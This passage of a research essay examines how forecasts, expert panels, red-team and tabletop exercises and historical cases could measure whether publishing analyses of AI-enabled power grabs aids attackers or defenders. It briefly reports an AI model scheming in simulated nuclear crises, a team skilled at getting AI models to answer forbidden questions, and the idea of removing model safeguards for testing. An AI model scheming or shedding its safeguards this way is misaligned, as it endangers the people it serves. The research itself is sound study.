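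Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates of how future trial results would change the risk also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus. It may reflect better evidence, but people's estimates also converge when they see one another's answers, whether or not the group is right.

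Political forecasts may be harder still. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews well-known predictions about AI and concludes that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, was roughly on track about the technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. This sample is small and selective, and the virology forecasts were badly wrong even though they were technical. But forecasters can at least start from a trend line when predicting AI capabilities, and they have no such line for how officials respond to a report.

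### What people have estimated so far

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 16 November 2026, gives the most detailed numerical estimate of the risk to date. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, this scenario adds about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

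Most of the 23% involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to less, about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. Torges leaves out cases where power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it, and gives no estimates for less likely actors such as terrorist groups or individual officers.

Torges says the numbers combine "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can help keep the figures consistent with one another, but it adds no outside data. Each route has a range, and the total is the sum of the midpoints. For an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, the range is 2% to 10%, with a midpoint of 6%. Because the top of that range is five times the bottom, another analyst might prefer the geometric mean, √(2 × 10), which is about 4.5%. If every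 route's range had the same ratio of top to bottom, using geometric means would reduce the total from 23% to about 17%.

Nearly all the routes also depend on whether control of one country leads to control of the world. Torges assigns a probability of about 70% to a country gaining a decisive advantage over all others, but is fairly uncertain about this estimate. If it applied equally to every route, changing it to 50% would lower the total to about 16%, and changing it to 90% would raise the total to about 30%.

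Others doubt that AI makes seizing power as easy as such estimates imply. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on experience as a US company commander responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters. Steckler argues that most military equipment is physically guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet, and that armed forces replace it slowly. The US Defense Department, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler accepts that each obstacle could be overcome but thinks it unlikely that someone would overcome them all. If a takeover required ten steps, and each had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all ten would be about 11%.

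Steckler writes about rogue AI that uses military force. A president who already commands the armed forces would not need to capture their equipment, but slow adoption would still delay the point at which the president could do without soldiers who might refuse an order. Steckler multiplies the chances of getting past each obstacle to a takeover, which makes a takeover look unlikely, while Torges adds up the chances of many routes, which makes the total look high. A careful estimate needs both operations.

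Another doubt is whether rulers could control the engineers who run their AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises *The AI Autocrat*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier. They agree with Davidson and colleagues that AI could let a ruler monitor or replace disloyal subordinates. But they argue that the ruler would then depend on a few engineers who could delay or hide a warning, and whose work is too technical for the ruler to check. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. These dependencies make a ruler's power less secure, but they don't necessarily protect anyone else's freedom, because engineers with that much influence could help someone else take over.

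Torges estimates the risk and the others dispute parts of that estimate, but none of them estimates how much a publication changes the risk. Someone who accepts the 23% and someone who thinks it is ten times too high could still agree that the Forethought report raised the risk by a twentieth, or that it lowered the risk. Steckler's point that policymakers and national security professionals are likely to dismiss dramatic takeover scenarios does bear on net uplift. If they react the same way to scenarios about people seizing power, defenders will learn less from a publication that relies on such scenarios.

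### When the sign is unknown

Suppose a panel did estimate the effect of the report on the invented leader whose baseline risk is 0.2%. The experts conclude that what attackers learn changes the risk by somewhere between nothing and +20%, and that what defenders learn changes it by somewhere between −20% and nothing. Treating both as percentages of the baseline and adding them gives these results:

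| Attackers' effect | Defenders' effect | Net change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20% | −0.04 |
| None | None | 0 |
| +20% | −20% | 0 |
| +20% | None | +0.04 |

The net effect runs from −0.04 to +0.04 percentage points. Among 100,000 such leaders, the report might prevent up to 40 successful power grabs or cause up to 40. The panel would have estimated how large the effect could be, but not whether publishing was a good idea.

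To tell whether publication raises or lowers the risk, the experts would need ranges for the attackers' and defenders' effects that do not overlap in size. If they could narrow the attackers' effect to between nothing and +5%, and the defenders' to between −20% and −10%, the net effect would run from −0.04 to −0.01, and publication would reduce the risk across the whole range. Averaging the experts' estimates cannot substitute for narrowing the ranges. If half the panel expects +0.03 and the other half −0.03, the average is zero, which nobody on the panel believes. Partly for this reason, Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every individual estimate beside the group's.

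Even narrow ranges would deserve trust only if experts had some way to get them right, and power grabs are too rare for any realistic record to show whether 0.2% or 0.24% was the better estimate. Experts also disagree far more about the baseline risk than about how much a report might change it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. If an analyst asked for the risk with and without a publication and subtracted one from the other, the difference could easily reflect only how the experts rounded their answers. Asking directly for the percentage change avoids this and lets experts who disagree about the baseline agree about the effect, but the analyst would still not know how many power grabs the percentage represents.

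Nor would a panel of 12 necessarily provide 12 opinions. Torges notes that much of the analysis in the post already appears in the Forethought report and the 80,000 Hours profile, and Hadshar worked on both of those. If the experts have all read the same few texts, they are likely to make the same mistakes. A standard formula gives the number of independent experts that a panel is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

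Here *n* is the number of experts and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With 12 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the panel provides less information than two independent experts would.

Some of those experts may also have a stake in the answer. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar judged that work on countermeasures is less useful to a power-seeker than detailed descriptions of the threat, having just helped to write a report that contained both. That judgment may well be right, but people who have published an analysis would find it uncomfortable to conclude that it did harm, and they published it because they expected it to help. They can explain to a panel what they included and why, and leave the scoring to others.

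### Questions a panel could answer better

Expert panels may be better at comparing versions of a report than at estimating how much it raises the risk. Researchers could show experts several versions and ask which would be most useful to an attacker and which to a defender. One version might describe weaknesses in general terms, for example, and another might leave out the invented scenarios. Even a small panel could show a clear preference. If two versions were equally useful to attackers and 12 experts chose between them independently, at least 10 would pick one particular version only about 2% of the time. Agreement would not prove the experts right, and it would be weaker evidence if they relied on the same sources. An author who has already decided to publish could still use the ranking to choose a version, but not to judge whether even the safest version is worth publishing.

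Researchers can also ask experts to forecast outcomes that can be checked later. Before publication, a panel could forecast how many of 50 legislative offices will have heard of the report a year later, whether any AI company will adopt a safeguard it recommends, and how many of its main ideas will appear in work by people who had not read it. The last forecast would help estimate the baseline, because an attacker might also have reached ideas that others soon reach independently. Checking the forecasts would give experts feedback they otherwise lack, and analysts could use the experts' scores as weights in Cooke's model. Researchers would learn more about defenders than about attackers, because people planning a power grab don't act in public as legislators and companies do.

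A mixed panel would reduce the overlap in what its members have read. Coup scholars know how often plots fail and why soldiers change sides. Security officials have a better idea of what insiders already know, which is the part of the baseline that outsiders find hardest to judge. AI researchers know more about what the systems can do and how soon they might do more. Each group would also have to defend assumptions that its own members rarely question. Gunitsky argues that AI systems will need engineers to maintain them for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run by themselves. If the researcher is right, rulers will no longer need engineers who could betray them, and a report that warns about rulers with obedient machines describes a more serious danger. A panel that included people with both views could turn the disagreement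 into a forecast with a deadline, such as whether a large government department will run an AI system for a year without human maintenance before 2030.

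## What red-team and tabletop exercises can test

Researchers can ask people to play the power-grabber instead of asking experts how much a power-grabber would gain from a publication. In a red-team exercise, people take the adversary's side to find out what an adversary could achieve. In a tabletop exercise, they play several sides of an invented crisis, usually with a referee who decides which moves succeed. Both exercises produce a plan or a series of moves that judges can examine, which an expert panel does not. But the players are only pretending, and no published exercise seems to have measured what a governance analysis adds to anyone's plans.

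### Two tests of what information adds

In spring 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to design one from unclassified sources alone. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown country that would next build a bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track.

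A third physicist joined in 1965 and one of the first two left in 1966. The team finished that December, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a weapons designer at the laboratory, told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Two other reviewers had doubts. According to the Nuclear Museum, the laboratory's own calculations differed from some of the physicists' results, but censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered.

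Wellerstein (2012) recalls in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the summary report drew attention when the government declassified it in 2003, because an official study had found essentially no secrets left in weapon design. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. A report that correctly calls a power grab feasible gives its readers the same kind of knowledge.

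The experiment had no comparison group, so it measured a baseline and not uplift. It showed what capable people could do without the secrets, which limits how much the secrets could have added for people like them. Researchers could run a similar test on power grabs by asking former officials who have not read the Forethought report to list, in general terms, how AI might help a small group take power, and then counting how many of the report's main ideas appear. If most of them appeared within a few days, such readers would have little to learn from the report. But asking the question also points out the danger, so the test could not measure how many people would have thought of it unprompted.

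RAND, an American research organisation, added a comparison group in a study of biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and one of two AI models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan for one of four fictional groups. The 12 main teams had three members each, ideally a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of AI models. The three extra teams, whose members had other backgrounds, all had AI.

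Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9, met for two days to discuss their differences, and then scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues took the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other.

| Teams | Access | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 main teams | Internet only | 3.52 |
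| 8 main teams | Internet and AI | 3.30 |
| 2 teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI | Internet and AI | 1.69 |
| 1 team skilled at getting around AI safeguards | Internet and AI | 5.24 |

Among the 12 main teams, those with AI scored 0.22 points lower. A gap at least this large would arise about 64% of the time if AI made no difference (p = 0.64). The individual scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8, so AI could have added most of a point to these teams' scores, which averaged only 3.4, without the study detecting it.

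Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would need a sample ten times as large. Required sample size usually grows with the inverse square of the change to be detected, which suggests a sample about 20 times as large. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that readers should use the findings to design better studies rather than treat them as conclusive.

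A team's background seems to have mattered more than AI. The highest-scoring team had no biological or operational experience, and its members had joined because they were good at making AI models answer forbidden questions. But their chat logs and interviews suggest that they did well mainly because they read the scientific literature carefully. Mouton and colleagues conclude that published papers may help an attacker more reliably than the AI models they tested, and are perhaps more worrying. This conclusion bears more directly on the uplift from publications than their main result does, but it rests on one team. Only four judges scored that team's plan, and it didn't go through the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same deduction, it would probably have come second.

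### Exercises about political power

The players in the best-known political exercises had far more relevant experience. The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes four exercises, held in June 2020, about a disputed US election. Sixty-seven people played, including former governors, campaign staff, journalists and security experts. They formed seven teams: the two presidential campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. A team could attempt any action. The other teams argued about whether it would work, referees weighed the arguments, and dice added chance.

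The organisers began each of the four exercises with a different election result. In all four, the team playing Donald Trump's campaign immediately cast doubt on the official count, and the report judged that Trump was likely to contest a real defeat by legal and illegal means. Trump did contest the result that November, and supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The exercises deserve some credit for this forecast, because they took place before Trump suggested in an interview that he might not accept losing. But the organisers had set up the project in late 2019 because they already feared that his administration would disrupt the election.

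The report acknowledges that the games left some questions open. The teams rarely compromised, but the organisers could not tell whether this predicted real behaviour or happened because the game rewarded partisan moves. Players representing the armed forces refused to take sides, perhaps because they had just watched real commanders act cautiously. The organisers had also recruited too few people from state governments and protest movements to judge how those groups would respond.

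Nils Gilman, who co-founded that project, also helped lead the Democracy Futures Project, which ran five exercises in May and June 2024 about a second Trump presidency. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, hosted them. The New Republic's *I Helped Run "War Games" on Trump's Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* reports almost 200 players, while the Brennan Center, quoted in *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, counted 175. Retired generals played generals, former senators played senators, and officials from Trump's first administration took part. In The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*, one of the leaders explains that who controlled Congress and which policy areas the players could use varied between exercises.

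None of the five exercises ended in mass violence, and the players representing the administration struggled to carry out their most ambitious plans. But lawsuits did little to stop them, protests often backfired, and their opponents failed to coordinate. The organisers had told players to use only moves that Trump had publicly proposed or supported. This rule kept the exercises close to real politics, but it meant they could not show what a would-be power-grabber might learn from a new idea.

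Neither project gave a document to some teams and withheld it from others. Their reports are themselves governance analyses, though, because they describe which safeguards failed under pressure. Judicial Watch's *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020) presented the first project's exercises as preparation for "Seizing Power by Abandoning the Lawful Election Process". Some readers thus took a warning about one side as evidence against the other. If such readers conclude that they must act first, a defensive exercise has raised the chance of an attempt without improving anyone's plan.

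Conservative groups also ran exercises. The Claremont Institute's *79 Days Report* (2020) described a simulation of a contested result and concluded, like the Transition Integrity Project, that the winner would probably not be known on election night. This agreement is more convincing because the two groups have opposed politics, but the Claremont report links to the earlier one, so the two reports were not fully independent. *Anticipating Election Disruptions to Ensure a Safe Transition of Presidential Power* (Ellwanger, Howell and DeVore, 2024) reported on a new series of exercises under the name Transition Integrity Project.

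### Exercises about advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which players representing governments and technology companies race to develop AI that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players tried to accumulate computing power, data and researchers. Stealing AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common moves. Players representing companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.

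These findings come from an independent specialist's interviews with the three lead facilitators about their experience. It is hard to know which patterns the game itself produced, because there was no alternative version of the rules to compare against. The facilitators also noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. People may be even worse at imagining a leader who intends to end elections.

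More recent exercises have focused on how governments would respond to an emergency. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same scenario four times, with players acting as senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers while criminals exploited a fictional AI model that the government had backed.

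In both cases the players are defenders facing an outside threat. In an AI-enabled power grab, the adversary might be one of the defenders' own leaders. No published exercise appears to have focused on that scenario, and none of these exercises tested whether reading a particular analysis changed what players did.

### Testing a publication with matched teams

A test of a publication could combine RAND's random assignment with the opposing teams of the political games. Researchers would recruit teams with experience of government, the armed forces or AI, and pair those with similar backgrounds. A coin toss would decide which team in each pair read the publication. The other would read a text of the same length about AI in government that didn't discuss power grabs, so that both spent equal time preparing. All the teams would then plan a seizure of power in the same invented country, in broad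 terms only. They could also revise an earlier plan after reading, since Gupta and colleagues found that help with creating a plan can differ from help with improving one.

Judges should not know which teams had read the analysis, but a team that has just read about "secret loyalties" may reveal this by using the phrase. An editor could replace such phrases before judging. To check whether this worked, the judges could try to guess which plans came from teams that had read the analysis. If they guessed right much more often than chance, the blinding would have failed.

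A plan that looks strong on paper may fail when somebody resists it, so each attacking team needs opponents. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a defensive exercise that could serve as a model, though it has no results yet. Participants learn about a manipulation campaign in stages. At each stage they record what they have noticed, how confident they are, what they would do and what evidence would change their minds. The exercise compares three ways of analysing the campaign, and researchers could use the same design to compare defenders who had read a report with defenders who had not.

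Randomising both sides gives four combinations. In this invented example, judges score how well the power grab has gone, from 1 to 9, after the defenders have responded:

| Attackers read the analysis | Defenders read the analysis | Average score of the power grab |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4.0 |
| Yes | No | 4.6 |
| No | Yes | 3.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.8 |

Within the exercise, gross uplift is the rise of 0.6 from the first row to the second, and net uplift is the fall of 0.2 from the first row to the last. The score is lowest in the third row, where defenders are briefed privately, but this would be a realistic option only if the organisers could keep the briefing from officials who might misuse it.

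Measuring differences this small would take many teams. For two groups of equal size, the number of teams needed in each is roughly:

*n* ≈ 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect and *σ* is the typical spread of scores between teams. The two *z* values are the same as in the earlier formula and add up to 2.8. In RAND's 12 main teams, *σ* was about 0.9. The table uses the unrounded *σ* and counts only the attacking side, in teams of three.

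| Difference to detect | Teams in each group | Attacking players in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 13 | 78 |
| 0.6 points | 35 | 210 |
| 0.2 points | 312 | 1,872 |

If every player worked RAND's maximum of 80 hours, the study in the last row would take about 150,000 hours. Matching teams so that their scores had a correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of teams needed. The study would still need more teams than RAND used just to detect the gross effect in the invented example. With fewer, it would probably produce an interval so wide that both sides of the argument could cite it. Even the 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were too few for a clear answer.

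### What the score would leave out

A reliable difference of 0.6 points would show that readers wrote plans that judges preferred, or that fared better against a defending team. To convert that difference into a change in the probability of a successful power grab, researchers would need to know how often plans with a given score succeed. RAND's judges had no such figures, and none exist for AI-enabled power grabs. The 2020 election gave researchers a rare chance to compare an exercise with what followed, but one election is not enough to show whether a plan that scores 6 succeeds twice as often as one that scores 4.

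Planning is also only part of the work. An appendix to the Nth Country report estimated that the main production plant would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run it. A power grab similarly needs the loyalty of troops, officials and engineers, which a player can simply assume in a plan. This is again a problem of construct validity, which realistic opponents would reduce but not remove.

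Players also have different motives from real adversaries. The Nth Country physicists chose the harder of two approaches partly because they found it more appealing, and the laboratory's reviewers observed that a government might have cared more about quick results. In RAND's study, one team used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario. A player may try a bold move because it is interesting, where an official who could go to prison for it would wait.

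*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict. If that also applies to exercises about power grabs, an abstract scenario would make players too willing to use force, whether or not they had read the publications. If it affected both groups equally, it would not necessarily bias the comparison, but it could hide an effect of reading on willingness, because players who are already prepared to try anything cannot become more willing.

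The Democracy Futures Project recruited former generals and senior officials, which partly answers the objection that students are poor stand-ins for people with power. But these players had volunteered for an exercise about protecting democracy, no longer held the offices they were playing, and had no access to a real ministry's staff, systems or secrets. Even with such players, it would remain uncertain whether an exercise's results apply to the few people who have both the position and the ambition to seize power.

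The exercise could also produce the harmful plan it was meant to assess. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment received security clearances at the start, because American law would treat any weapon design they produced as secret from the moment it existed. The government still withholds most of the results, including the list of public sources the physicists used. Private researchers studying power grabs could not rely on such a law. They could keep the country fictional, limit plans to broad categories and destroy them after scoring, but each precaution would make the plans less realistic, and the players would still remember what they had worked out.

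Researchers could avoid much of this danger by testing only defenders. They would write one power-grab scenario, give the analysis to a random half of many groups of officials, and then run the scenario with every group. They might measure how early each group recognises the power grab, or whether it asks the right institution to intervene. Because every group would face the same events, scores should vary less than in a contest between two teams. Such a study would estimate the defenders' share of net uplift without asking anyone to plan an attack, but it would not measure gross uplift.

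### AI models as players and judges

AI models could stand in for the hundreds of human teams that researchers cannot afford to recruit. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models in simulated nuclear crises, points out that models can play thousands of games. Some of the models' reasoning resembled that of people. Claude managed escalation much as a sophisticated human leader might, GPT showed an optimism that resembled wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed in a way the study calls Machiavellian. Because the models differed so much, an estimate of uplift could depend on which one researchers chose. Ten thousand games would give a narrow interval for the effect on that model, but the effect on people could lie well outside it.

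Military researchers have tried to make AI adversaries more lifelike. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about an Arctic conflict between NATO and Russia. The game tested whether an AI adversary could pursue consistent aims over several turns and behave in ways experts would find realistic. For *Red Kraken*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, trained an AI agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations, then had it play China against members of two congressional committees. An agent meant to imitate someone attempting an AI-enabled power grab would have no documented cases to learn from.

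Using AI players in a with-and-without test raises two further problems. First, a recent model may have been trained on the Forethought report or articles about it, so researchers may be unable to withhold the report as they could from a person. An older model would be a cleaner control but a weaker player. Second, Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules that stop AI systems from assisting with coups, and a model that follows such rules may decline to play or may play badly. One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. Removing the safeguards would make the test more informative, but it would also create a model that could assist with a real coup.

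Epstein (2026) found in *Thumb on the scale* that the result can depend on how much freedom an AI judge has, even though using AI only to score what people have done looks safer. Epstein took 378 moves from nine games and kept every dice roll the same, so only the rulings could change the outcomes. When AI judges started from a rulebook's figure for a move's difficulty and could adjust it, rerunning the same judge changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When they set the difficulty without that figure, rerunning the same judge changed 14% to 16%.

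Averages can hide such changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI judges changed how often that finding appeared. Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that always gave the same wrong ruling would have scored well. Human referees may be no more consistent, but nobody asked those in the Transition Integrity Project to rule on the same moves twice, so their consistency is unknown.

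Researchers could check an AI judge by giving it pairs of plans that experts had already ranked, but they would need many pairs. If the judge agreed with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, so the judge might be little better than guessing. The experts could also be wrong, since nobody would have tried the plans.

An inaccurate judge makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose the team that read an analysis produces the better plan in 70% of matched pairs. A judge who picks the better plan 80% of the time will favour that team in 62% of pairs. At 60% accuracy, the figure falls to 54%, and researchers would need about nine times as many pairs to distinguish it from an even split. This assumes the judge's mistakes are unrelated to which team read the analysis. If a model used as the judge gave higher scores to plans that sounded like a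 research report, the exercise could show uplift where there was none.

### Finding gaps without measuring uplift

People who run these exercises can reply that measuring uplift was never the main purpose. A red team needs to get past a safeguard only once to show that it can fail. RAND's study found no measurable uplift, but it did show that the two AI models' safeguards differed considerably. In the Democracy Futures Project, the opposition's failure to coordinate gave the organisers reason to recommend shared legal help and a clearer leadership structure, even though they had not estimated how likely a power grab was. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that several independent groups test whether AI models follow their rules.

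Exercises are worth holding because defenders can fix a weakness without knowing how much it would have helped an attacker. Defenders learn much less from an exercise that finds none. If each team has a 10% chance of noticing a particular gap, 12 teams working independently will all miss it about 28% of the time. Players may also find gaps that exist only in the game. The Transition Integrity Project, for example, acknowledged that it was unclear how realistic some of its teams' successes with state officials were.

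The reply does not help organisers decide what to publish. Warning the responsible institution first, as computer security researchers do, works less well when its own leaders are the people most likely to exploit the gap. Organisers might warn a court, an auditor or an opposition party instead, then run the same scenario a year later with new players to see whether the gap has closed.

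## What historical analogues can show

A historical analogue is a past case that researchers use to judge a present one. Unlike players in an exercise, who only pretend to want power, the people in these cases really meant to cause harm, and they may have drawn on something that others had published. None of the cases involves an AI-enabled power grab, but people have made strong claims about the influence of books about coups, a manual for overthrowing dictators, public warnings about weapons, and reports of software flaws. Only software has enough events for researchers to count, so they have to examine the other cases one at a time.

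### The traces a text should leave

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence each step should have left. A text helps someone seize power only if that person takes in its content, acts differently as a result, and succeeds partly because of the difference.

A purchase record, an underlined copy or a quotation can suggest that a plotter read a text. Signs that the plotter acted on it can include notes that connect a passage to a decision, drafts of a plan that changed after the reading, or testimony from fellow plotters. The text must also have appeared before the plotter adopted any idea attributed to it. To show that the text contributed to success, investigators would need evidence that the plot would probably have failed without the changes it prompted.

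A trace is worth more the harder it is to explain without the text. Bayes' rule expresses this:

P(helped | trace) = P(trace | helped) × P(helped) / P(trace)

In this invented example, an investigator starts with a 5% belief that a book helped a particular plotter:

| Finding | Chance of finding it if the book helped | Chance of finding it if the book did not help | New belief that the book helped |
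|---|---|---|---|
| The plotter owned a copy | 80% | 40% | About 10% |
| A full search turns up no copy | 20% | 60% | About 2% |
| Dated drafts show the plan changing after the reading, in a way the book recommends | 20% | 1% | About 51% |

Owning the book is weak evidence that plotters learned from it, because people who plan coups are likely to own books about coups either way. The changed drafts would be close to what political scientists call a smoking gun, evidence that is often missing even when a claim is true but is hard to explain if the claim is false. If the plotters repeated a mistake found only in the book, that would be even stronger evidence.

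A text cannot have helped plotters who had no access to it, even through someone else. Otherwise, a lack of evidence that they used it counts against the claim that it helped them only if such evidence would probably have survived. It counts if police seized a complete set of diaries and drafts and none of them mentions the text or its ideas, but it means very little if the plotters burned their papers.

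### Handbooks on coups

In 1931 the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, a former Fascist activist, published *Technique du coup d'État* in Paris. He treated the capture of a modern state as a technical problem more than a political one, and said he wanted to show how to defend a state as well as how to seize it. His main cases included the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in 1917 and Mussolini's rise in 1922. All of them happened before he wrote the book, so the people best placed to use such knowledge had already worked it out themselves.

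Leon Trotsky, who had led the insurrection in Petrograd, ridiculed Curzio Malaparte's *Technique du coup d'état* in a 1932 lecture and denied that technique could bring about an insurrection without the right political conditions. If he was right, even a very attentive reader would have gained little, because a book cannot create those conditions. Hitler's government banned the book and Mussolini's kept it out of Italy, which shows that rulers noticed it. But no plotters seem to have left drafts or notes showing that it changed their plans.

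The better-known handbook is Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, first published in 1968. The story most often told about its influence is that General Mohamed Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister, owned a copy. In August 1972, Oufkir tried to kill King Hassan II by having air force jets attack his plane. The king survived, and Oufkir died soon afterwards. The story is plausible, but no inventory of Oufkir's papers or annotated page from his copy seems to have been made public to support it.

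Even confirmation that Oufkir had a copy of Luttwak's book would be weak evidence that it helped him, because he had better sources. According to Executed Today's *1972*, he had violently put down another coup attempt against the same king 13 months earlier. He had seen how a coup failed, and he knew the army, the court and the king's habits. To show that the book helped, an investigator would have to find a feature of the 1972 plan that came from Luttwak and not from that experience. The case offers only an unconfirmed report about what Oufkir read and no evidence that he acted on it, and his coup failed.

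The publisher also claims an effect on defenders, writing in its description of the revised edition of Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016) that the original "inspired anti-coup precautions around the world". This is possible, but publishers like to present their books as influential, and governments were protecting themselves against coups long before the original was published in 1968. Minutes of a defence ministry meeting that cited the book before a reorganisation would be good evidence, but the publisher mentions nothing like this in the description.

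Luttwak's handbook may also have discouraged some readers from attempting a coup. Political Wire (2020) quotes the commentator David Frum, who thinks the book's important point is that coups are "almost impossible in highly advanced societies". An ambitious officer in a rich democracy who believed this would be less likely to try. Davidson and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in the Forethought report, that advanced AI could make a coup feasible in an established democracy. So even if the handbook had never encouraged anyone, it would be a poor guide to how the report affects readers' beliefs about a coup's chances of success.

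### A manual for resistance

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, wrote *From Dictatorship to Democracy* for opponents of Burma's military government. It first appeared in Bangkok in 1993 and is now available in more than 30 languages. Sharp wanted readers to act on it, so its influence should be easier to find than that of most texts. If a text written to be used, distributed for free and taught in workshops left little evidence of its influence, a researcher should not expect a policy report to leave much.

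Sharp's influence in Serbia is fairly well documented. In 2000 Robert Helvey, a retired US Army colonel who worked with Sharp, taught Sharp's ideas to members of the student movement Otpor, and Slobodan Milošević fell from power that October. Otpor's leaders have acknowledged the influence. But they had founded the movement in 1998 and had already developed much of its style, so the teaching may have improved a campaign that was already under way. Milošević had also lost an election and a war, and police officers refused to defend him. The Serbian case is therefore strong evidence that activists read Sharp and reasonable evidence that they acted on his ideas, but how much he contributed to the outcome remains uncertain.

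Sharp's influence on the uprising in Egypt was more strongly disputed. After Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011, American newspapers credited Sharp with inspiring the protesters. Many Egyptian activists objected that this gave a foreign scholar the credit for Egyptians' years of strikes, organising and personal risk, and some mocked the idea on Twitter. Sharp himself said the credit belonged to the Egyptians.

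Both sides had some evidence. An activist from the April 6 movement, one of the groups behind the protests, had trained in Belgrade with veterans of Otpor in 2009. That is a documented route from Sharp's ideas to Cairo, but it depended on people more than on the text. Most of the crowd had probably never heard of Sharp, though they could have followed organisers who had. The critics could point to other causes that would have been enough to start protests, above all the revolution in Tunisia a few weeks before. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find decisions that the organisers would have made differently without Sharp, and then show that the army abandoned Mubarak partly because of those decisions.

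Burma gets less attention in these arguments. Sharp wrote the manual for its opposition, but the generals held on to power for nearly two more decades. Anyone who counts Serbia and Egypt as successes for the manual should also count Burma as a failure.

Governments can also treat possession of a manual like Sharp's as evidence of a plot. In 2015 Angolan police arrested young activists who had been meeting to discuss a book based on his. Prosecutors treated the reading group as preparation for a rebellion, and in 2016 a court sentenced 17 people to prison, though they were soon released. If investigators apply the same reasoning to a failed power grab, they may overstate the influence of any publications they find in the plotters' possession.

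### Warnings that reached al-Qaeda

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote a memo to al-Qaeda's military commander about chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. The memo is among the closest examples of an adversary saying in private that public warnings gave him an idea.

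The memo survives because someone stole two computers from al-Qaeda's office in Kabul on the night before the city fell in November 2001. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought them for $1,100, according to ArtsJournal (2004). Al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand text documents. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the *Journal* said US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. Cullison later published a translation of the memo in *The Atlantic*.

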